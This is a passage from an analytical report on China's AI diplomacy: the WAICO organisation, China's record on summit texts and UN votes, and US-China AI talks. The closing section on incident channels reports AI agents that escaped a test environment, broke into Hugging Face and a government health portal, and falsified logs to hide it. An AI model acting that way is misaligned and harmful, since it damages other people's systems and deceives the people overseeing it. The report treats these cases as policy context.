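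The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany were not among the founders. China is the only country in the table whose models come near the frontier, although Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that Russia is one of the few countries with large language models of its own.

China had more success with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded a decade ago. Britain, France and Germany joined despite American disapproval. The bank offered them shares in a lender and a chance at contracts. WAICO mainly offers help with AI, which rich countries need less, and joining it would mean entering a Chinese-led body in a field where they regard China as a security risk.

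The membership is varied and includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, large democracies that also do business with American technology companies. Three days after the signing, Xinhua wrote that members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. That freedom makes joining easier, but it also means that a signature is little indication of whether a government will side with China in a dispute with the United States.

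### What members have agreed to

The agreement establishing WAICO defines it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organisation's stated aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Kazakhstan's summary restricts this to civilian uses.

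Xinhua listed three priorities for WAICO's work. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that have models or equipment to offer with countries that need them, and to encourage shared open-source development. The third is to support the UN, including the Global Digital Compact. RCC describes WAICO's functions in more technical terms, as harmonising technical standards, helping different systems work together and supporting open source.

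These are all services to members. None of the summaries from Xinhua, RCC or the Kazakh and Russian governments mentions a power to inspect laboratories, set limits on models or punish members. Xinhua also promised that membership would not place "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development. That wording still allows necessary restrictions, but it was plainly meant to reassure governments that joining carries little risk.

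The agreement also covers WAICO's structure, decision-making procedures and membership rules. Xinhua did not describe the procedures or mention a budget, though both will affect how much control China has. If members decide by consensus, as the references to sovereign equality and consultation suggest, any of them could block a rule, including one proposed by China. But if China pays for most of the staff and programmes, it could steer the organisation through the budget without winning votes.

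The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and would now push to get the organisation running, according to Yicai. Four months after the ceremony, WAICO had 38 signatories and one ratification, and China was still setting it up.

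Russia followed with a government decree accepting the agreement, which the broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. The Russian Foreign Ministry then had to notify China, which as depositary keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. If the date applies to the agreement, WAICO legally came into existence within five months of the signing.

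### Whether WAICO competes with the UN

China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, so critics ask why it needs its own organisation, WAICO. WAICO's work overlaps with the UN's. The General Assembly created a forum for governments to discuss AI policy, and WAICO will also hold policy exchanges. UN agencies train officials in poorer countries and help write technical standards, and WAICO's functions include both. A small foreign ministry may have only one or two people who follow AI, so sending them to meetings in Shanghai would leave them less time for those in Geneva.

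The timing also looks awkward, because China gathered ministers in Shanghai to found WAICO in July 2026, the same month that the UN's Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva. Hosting an organisation gives a country advantages that are hard to get elsewhere. The host usually supplies many of the staff, sees drafts early and can surround a meeting with its own companies, as China did by holding the WAICO signing on the eve of the World AI Conference.

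China replies that WAICO serves the UN. Foreign ministry officials call the proposal a practical way to "practice multilateralism", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), and the agreement refers to the UN Charter. Beijing can also point to UN Secretary-General Guterres, who attended the ceremony and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He probably would not have attended if he saw WAICO as a threat to the UN.

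Guterres's remarks were not a full endorsement, however. In the same speech, as Xinhua quotes it, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's members. It can offer membership to the others, but it cannot represent countries that decline. Guterres also has a reason to be polite, because he needs Chinese support for the UN's work on AI, especially now that Washington has turned against that work.

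A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily praises the ratification and describes global AI governance as badly fragmented, with too little representation for developing countries. WAICO may help with representation, but China's case is weaker on fragmentation, because WAICO adds one more institution.

The charge that WAICO rivals the UN seems weak on aid, because poorer countries need far more training and computing power than the UN can pay for, and a second provider takes nothing away from the first. The charge is stronger on rules. If WAICO's members agreed on a standard among themselves and brought it to the UN for other states to accept or reject without changes, China would be doing what it accuses the United States and its allies of doing. WAICO has not yet had the chance to do this, so for now the charge is a prediction about how China will use it.

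### Rules, standards and customers

The method's clearest result has been legitimacy for China. When Chinese diplomats say that their approach has broad international support, they can cite a resolution with more than 140 co-sponsors and a treaty with 38 signatories. This helps China answer the complaint that it talks about the Global South only to serve itself. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in person in Shanghai and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. But such praise does not oblige governments to vote with China when a decision would hurt their own interests.

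Influence over standards could last longer. A technical standard might specify how an AI system exchanges data with other software, or how a laboratory tests it for errors. Once a government writes a standard into its purchasing rules, companies whose products already comply have an advantage. If WAICO's common standards were based on Chinese ones, Chinese companies would usually be the first to comply. WAICO would not replace the main international standards bodies, but it could help China within them. WAICO members belong to many of these bodies, and the International Organization for Standardization gives each national member one vote, so countries that had agreed on a position through WAICO could vote for it together.

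The founders speak most openly about markets. Grigorenko told Interfax that membership would help Russia promote its AI products abroad. Kazakhstan wants to narrow its technological gap, and Serbia wants research projects. WAICO's plan to match suppliers with buyers suits these aims, and China, which has the most to sell, is likely to benefit most. These stated reasons support Trivium China analyst Kendra Schaefer's view that WAICO is a way to spread Chinese technology, and they also suggest that the buyers know what they are getting and want it.

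WAICO could influence American developers if its members adopted a shared safety test and made passing it a condition of sale. Any company that wanted to sell in Brazil or Indonesia would then have to pass the test, even if its own government had never joined WAICO. The European Union's AI law already covers foreign companies this way, because it applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market.

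WAICO would find this much harder than the EU does. Each member would need its own law, enough skilled staff to run the test, and the willingness to turn away products that its businesses and consumers want. Open models are another problem because anyone can download one without a sale. A strict test would also heavily burden Chinese companies, which hope to sell in the same countries.

A direct limit on frontier models would be even more one-sided. With WAICO's present membership, it would apply to Chinese developers but not to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so Beijing has little reason to propose one there. Whether WAICO could ever be the forum for a treaty on such limits depends on who joins and on what terms.

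## Which international AI texts China has signed and which it has refused

China has endorsed the closing texts of four of the seven main AI summits held since 2023. None of those texts is legally binding, so an endorsement shows which ideas China was willing to support in public, but not much about what it would accept as law. The table covers the summits, three UN resolutions from 2025, the weapons talks in Geneva and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is the only text in the table that can bind states.

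| Text | Date | China's part in drafting | China | United States | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | At the summit; role unclear | Signed | Signed | No |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Outside the group | Not on the list | Signed | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Unclear | Not on the list | Signed | No |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | At the summit; role unclear | Signed | Refused | No |
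| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | Unclear | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| The Hague Call to Action (military) | 16 February 2023 | At the summit; role unclear | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action (military) | 10 September 2024 | At the summit; role unclear | Declined | Endorsed | No |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action (military) | 5 February 2026 | Unclear | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No |
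| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | Open to all UN members | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No |
| UN resolution on AI in the military domain | 2025 | Open to all UN members | Unconfirmed | Opposed | No |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 2025 | Open to all UN members | Against or abstained | Opposed | No |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2026 | Took part as a member | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | No |
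| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened 5 September 2024 | None | Could not sign | Signed | Yes, once ratified |

Summit hosts negotiate their texts in private, so China's part in the drafting is mostly unclear. China hosted none of the seven summits, but a guest can still ask for changes before agreeing to sign.

### Bletchley and the word "catastrophic"

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over objections from his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote asking him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

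China took part in the first day of the summit. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said Beijing was ready to work more closely with others on an international "governance framework", according to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Britain kept China out of the leaders' session on the second day, where a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing frontier models. That session issued a separate statement on safety testing, which leaders built on at the next summit, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). China had signed the broad declaration but had no part in the first practical arrangement to follow from it.

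China's signature on the declaration was still notable, because it meant accepting that a frontier model could do enormous harm without anyone intending it. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and names "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of danger. Much Chinese language about "controllable" AI can be read as a reference to censorship or foreign spying, but this wording is hard to read that way.

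China accepted very little else by signing the declaration. The signatories agreed to work together to understand the risks and act "as appropriate", and they allowed approaches to vary with "national circumstances". The declaration also covered the digital divide and help for developing countries, which are among China's usual requests. The official who represented China came from a ministry that advises on AI policy but does not control it. Xi Jinping is not known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI until July 2026, almost three years later. The signature is therefore better evidence of what Chinese scientists and diplomats found acceptable in 2023 than of what worried the leadership.

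### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, and China signed neither of its main texts. The leaders' declaration came from ten countries and the European Union, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The ten countries were the United States and nine of its allies and partners, so China probably never had the chance to sign.

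China is not listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which names the EU and 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing. The ministers agreed to work together to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They did not set any thresholds, but no other text in this series came as close to a limit on frontier AI. China's absence is only weak evidence that it objected to the idea, because the list doesn't show whether China refused to sign or had no opportunity to.

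The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025. China was among the 58 countries that signed the final statement, along with the EU and the African Union, according to China Daily (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (declaration quoted in Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris*, 2025). China Daily cited analysts who thought the American refusal made Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. But signing such a general text required no concessions from China, and Britain had complained that it was too vague about global governance and national security.

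China and the United States both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, making no concrete commitments, only voluntary ones such as pooling research capabilities. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), an Indian government information page, counts 91 countries and organisations. Russia also signed, according to ThePrint (2026). The declaration stressed respect for national sovereignty, which both Beijing and Washington could support even though they draw opposite conclusions from it about the UN.

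The four summits dealt only with civilian AI. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note at the top of the Paris statement saying that the Paris summit, like the earlier ones, covered only civilian AI. Governments discussed military AI elsewhere.

### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, 57 states endorsed a Call to Action. China and the United States endorsed it, while Brazil, India and South Africa attended but did not, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers had not invited Russia.

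The Call asked governments to keep talking and to share good practice. The signatories accepted that military use of AI "differs per state" (Dutch government, 2023) and wanted developing countries to benefit from it too. China could agree to all of this without changing what its armed forces did.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. This time 61 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action, which covered human oversight, risk assessment and compliance with international law. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministers' discussion, but chose not to support the blueprint, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Lee (2024) points out in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that this text was not legally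 binding either. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests in *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) that China opted out "likely for strategic reasons", which is plausible but too general to test. India and Israel also declined, so rivalry with Washington cannot be the only reason for declining.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a more demanding document. Its 20 principles include clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information on national oversight where security allows. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, according to a report in ThePrint. Yasmin Afina, a researcher quoted there, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, both record that China endorsed the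 2023 text. ThePrint's report leaves China out of that group, apparently by mistake.

The number of states that have signed the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. Neither China nor the United States has signed, and RSIS notes that every earlier REAIM document had the support of at least one of them. Pakistan, a founding member of China's own AI organisation, has signed.

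### Votes at the UN

China abstained in 2023 when the UN General Assembly first voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. The Assembly has voted on these weapons every year since. The number of states in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024 (Podar, 2024, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). In 2025, 164 states voted in favour, six voted against and seven abstained (UN General Assembly, 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

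China's later position is harder to establish. The UN's catalogue entry for the 2025 resolution lists China as an additional sponsor, but it also lists Russia, which led the resistance to a treaty on these weapons a year later. The entry may therefore well be wrong, and it isn't conclusive evidence of how China voted.

Two other resolutions in 2025 dealt with military AI more generally. The assembly's disarmament committee approved the broader one by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions. It approved the other, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear weapons command systems, by 115 to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

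China did not support the nuclear resolution. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, and attributes this to their reluctance to let others set conditions on their arsenals. China had already agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It evidently found this principle easier to accept in a bilateral statement than in a resolution for all nuclear powers.

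### What China would ban in Geneva

Talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular types of weapon. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. A conference there ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments instead agreed to spend up to two years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). An expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

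Russia did most to prevent a stronger outcome. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a report in the Guardian, describes Russian filibustering and American reluctance, and puts China among the states that expressed "support or willingness for a new protocol". A protocol would add to the convention and bind the states that accepted it. But the description is loose, because it also covers European and NATO states, and Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding law at the same conference.

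How much China's support is worth depends on which weapons it would ban. It set out a definition in a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018 and kept the core of it in another in 2022. A banned weapon would need at least five features:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
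- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that go beyond what people expected.

In 2018, Chinese diplomats proposed banning only the use of such weapons, which would have left states free to develop them. China's 2022 paper described such weapons as "unacceptable". Under the paper, other autonomous weapons would be acceptable, subject to regulation, if people kept control and could suspend them at any time.

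Critics object that China's ban would cover almost nothing, because a weapon has to meet all five conditions and no army wants one that it can't switch off. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal under the laws of war. The ban would not cover a drone that finds and kills soldiers without an operator's approval, as long as someone could recall it. The International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit that drone, because it wants to ban systems that directly target people as well as unpredictable ones.

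A narrow ban has an advantage, because Russia and the United States have resisted a broad one for years and might sign only a treaty with a short list of forbidden weapons. China's proposal would also regulate the weapons it permits, and strict regulation could matter more than the ban. The talks have never reached the stage where China would have to show how strict it would be. While Russia blocks negotiations, China can support a treaty without agreeing to the details.

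### The convention China could not sign

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. States that ratify it must ensure their use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

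China could not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, so its absence is not a refusal. Only the Council's members, the EU and the outside countries that had helped negotiate the convention, such as Japan, could sign it. Other countries can join later only if the existing parties unanimously invite them. China would still have had good reason to refuse, because a treaty that measures AI policy against democracy conflicts with China's demand that states respect one another's "social systems".

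### Promises by Chinese companies

Some Chinese developers have made more specific promises than their government. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including firms from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, according to a UK government press release. Zhipu AI of Beijing was the Chinese signatory. The companies promised to set thresholds, with advice from governments, at which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

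In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about how their systems work, but they did not make a comparable promise to stop.

Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and the companies that signed in Seoul choose their own thresholds. Still, a Chinese company endorsed the idea of a stopping point at the same summit where China did not sign the ministerial statement. The Chinese authorities do not seem to have considered the idea off limits for a private company, though the state made no such promise itself.

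### Five explanations for the pattern

A common explanation, that China signs texts that do not bind it, does not account for its refusals. The Seoul blueprint and the A Coruña document, which it refused, were no more binding than the Call to Action it endorsed in The Hague. Every text in the table that China signed is non-binding, but this proves little, because China could not sign the only binding one. China has also since ratified the founding treaty of its AI organisation, so it does not avoid binding agreements altogether.

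That treaty and China's UN resolution on capacity-building suggest another explanation, that China signs what it helped to write, though the summits fit this less well. Britain, the Netherlands, France and India led the meetings whose texts China endorsed. China may have secured changes to those texts in private, but it also took part in the Seoul military summit and still declined to endorse the text. The explanation fits the Seoul leaders' declaration and the European convention better, since other governments wrote them without China, but China had no real chance to sign either.

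Paris was the only one of the seven summits where China signed and the United States did not, so only Paris clearly fits the view, held by some, that China signs in response to American refusals. At the two Seoul summits, the United States endorsed the texts and China did not. At the other four, the two countries made the same choice, endorsing the texts of Bletchley, The Hague and New Delhi and staying out of the one from A Coruña. China's diplomats certainly made use of the American refusal in Paris, but there is no sign that they would have refused if the United States had signed.

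Reluctance to sign military texts explains only some of China's choices. China did not support the blueprint, the A Coruña document or the nuclear resolution, but it endorsed the Hague document and has said it is willing to accept a protocol on autonomous weapons. It was also absent from the Seoul ministers' statement, which was about civilian AI.

China's record seems to depend more on how specific a text is than on any of these factors. China endorsed general statements at Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi and The Hague. It did not sign the texts that began to describe what governments should do, such as agreeing on risk thresholds or assessing the risks of military systems. Its position on autonomous weapons also fits, since it supports a treaty in principle but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that its own forces would probably give up nothing. But the evidence is thin. China may not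 have had the chance to sign in Seoul in May 2024, and the military blueprint it declined that September was fairly modest. The United States also rejected the most detailed military text, so a dislike of specific commitments would not set China apart from its main rival.

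## The talks between China and the United States

China's agreements with the United States are short, general and non-binding, much like the summit texts it signed. They matter more than those texts because companies in these two countries build nearly all of the most capable models.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at their summit near San Francisco the previous November. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions, and the talks ended without an agreement.

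Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow commitment leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning and targeting systems that inform that decision, and it includes no way to verify compliance. But both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, which they have not done with every later claim of agreement.

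Official talks then lapsed until 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern rose in both countries after April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump visited Beijing in May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May, a few days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Guo did not say when it would take place or who would take part.

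Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of that summit and found that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was harsher, pointing out that nobody had signed anything in May and that the AI chips Washington had licensed for China still weren't reaching it four months later. Stan is fair about the chips but too severe about the talks, since the May agreement did lead to a meeting in September.

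According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the meeting because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China gathered its AI partners in Shanghai in July. The dates don't support this, since the presidents agreed to the dialogue two months before the WAICO signing.

Trade negotiators ended up leading the AI talks, mostly for convenience. They already met often and reliably, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The analysis predicted that having them in charge would shift the talks towards export controls, but this has not happened so far, if Jamieson Greer's account of the September agenda is right.

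### The September agreement

He Lifeng, Scott Bessent and Greer met in New York on 20 September. The Chinese report of the meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence, after the trade issues. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

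Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. That day, Trump said of Super Intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump was right that Beijing had not proposed a limit on frontier models, but Xi was asking for more than the status quo.

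The agreement came out in two versions. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese version. The table compares the two and adds what each government said after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
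|---|---|---|
| September: name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| September: purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| September: next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| September: incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| November: AI risks | "Joint guardrails", with no details (Trump) | More communication and coordination against safety risks (Xi) |
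| November: human control | People involved in military decisions (Bessent) | AI always under human control, with no mention of weapons (Xi) |
| November: form | Remarks to reporters and on television | Published summary of the meeting |

The September versions differ only in vocabulary. Both limit the dialogue to exchanging views, so either government could fulfil its part by attending and talking. Neither defines "incident". The November versions differ much more, and the American one consists of spoken claims that are not in the Chinese summary.

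### The dispute over the name

The White House said in September that the two presidents had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept using "AI". Four days after Xi's visit ended, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) cited a spokesperson who called the arrangement an inter-governmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese summary of Trump and Xi's November meeting used "artificial intelligence" throughout, and a day later, on 20 November, Trump repeated that Xi likes "super intelligence".

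Xi may simply have been polite about a word Trump likes. Beijing also has a practical reason not to adopt it, since a Chinese official who used it could seem to accept that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

The difference in naming could cause trouble in the incident channel. If an ordinary AI agent damaged a company's computers, one government could call it an AI incident while the other said it had nothing to do with super intelligence. A one-line definition would prevent that argument. The naming dispute is also a reason to be cautious about American officials' accounts of what Xi agreed to, since his own government did not follow through on this point.

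### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. This went beyond the September texts, which mention only views on risks and benefits. Engineers could do useful work on testing, but Bessent was describing an American expectation, and he warned his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

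He was also careful about the incident channel. According to the summary of his speech in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the two countries "are establishing" it, so it was apparently not yet working more than six weeks after the announcement.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. According to the Chinese summary in Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should cooperate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. The plan could cover AI, though neither government has promised that it will.

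Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Eight weeks earlier he had wanted to leave everything as it was. For now this is a statement of intent by one president. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls it a new move for him and notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would work on them or how they would apply in the two countries.

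### The claim about military decisions

Bessent was more specific when he told CNBC on the same day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

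The first commitment would require a person to be involved in every decision, down to a drone's choice of target, while the second would let machines choose the targets once a general had approved the operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that Washington has not said how much human involvement is enough.

VOA reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. There are at least three possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to a specific rule that Beijing preferred not to publish, although when China accepted a rule about weapons in 2024, it did so in writing. He may have said only that AI should stay under human control, and Bessent applied that to armies. Or the two men may have talked about weapons in general terms and come away with different impressions. The second explanation needs the fewest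 assumptions, because Xi's published sentence is broad enough to support Bessent's reading without stating it.

The agreement may not change much, even if it is exactly as Bessent described it. China already accepts autonomous weapons that someone can recall, according to its position in the Geneva weapons talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike has little control over the decision. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

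### What was due after Shenzhen

Both September texts promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The governments could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised round, since Bessent had said in advance that it would carry the dialogue forward.

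Trump and Xi expected to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to the Reuters report, the main business left for that meeting was the tariff cuts and the tariff truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The G20 was unlikely to produce an AI agreement because Washington had asked it not to govern the technology, so any outcome on guardrails in Miami would have to come from the two presidents.

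The trade agreements have moved faster. The Board of Trade, which the two leaders set up in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng reports that a working group on agriculture was to follow. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told her that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results there could build trust.

### How an incident channel would work

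The equipment for a hotline is cheap, and governments can install it in days. They need longer to agree on who will use the hotline, for what, and how soon.

Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies run the models, so a government without such a rule may learn of an accident from the news. The two governments would then have to agree on what counts as an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and a channel might cover either or both. The governments would also have to decide how serious an incident must be before one country has to tell the other.

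Each side also needs a contact point. Triolo thinks this would take dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. Lastly, the two sides need rules to protect sensitive information. Triolo doubts that the channel would last without them. By 17 November, public statements had not settled who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

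The two militaries have had time to work out answers to similar questions. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, their officers held their annual meeting in Shanghai to review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. A separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Unlike a warship, which has a flag and a captain, an AI agent can cross the world in seconds, and the people who run it may not know where it is.

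### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability, and the agent escapes its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and shuts down the patient records system. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA a similar example, and parts of it have already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

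The company first has to notice that its agents have carried out an attack. In the Hugging Face case, the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. That delay would be too long for a hospital waiting for its records.

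Then the company has to tell its government. Its lawyers may want to investigate first, since a report could lead to lawsuits or a criminal inquiry. A legal duty to report within hours would help, provided the penalty for failing to report was worse than the embarrassment of reporting.

Officials in Washington next have to decide whether the broken records system in Chengdu is an incident. Before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The failure in Chengdu does not threaten American security, so an official could conclude in good faith that no alert is due. The Chinese phrase, "AI-related incidents", is broad enough to cover it.

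The threshold determines when one country alerts the other. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to the other country's computers would be a likely trigger, while Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If an agent entered a hospital's network in China, Washington would warn Beijing immediately under Triolo's threshold, perhaps in time to save the records, but could wait until the hospital was already in trouble under Chan's. The lower threshold would produce more alerts, and as agents multiply, minor intrusions could become so common that nobody reads them.

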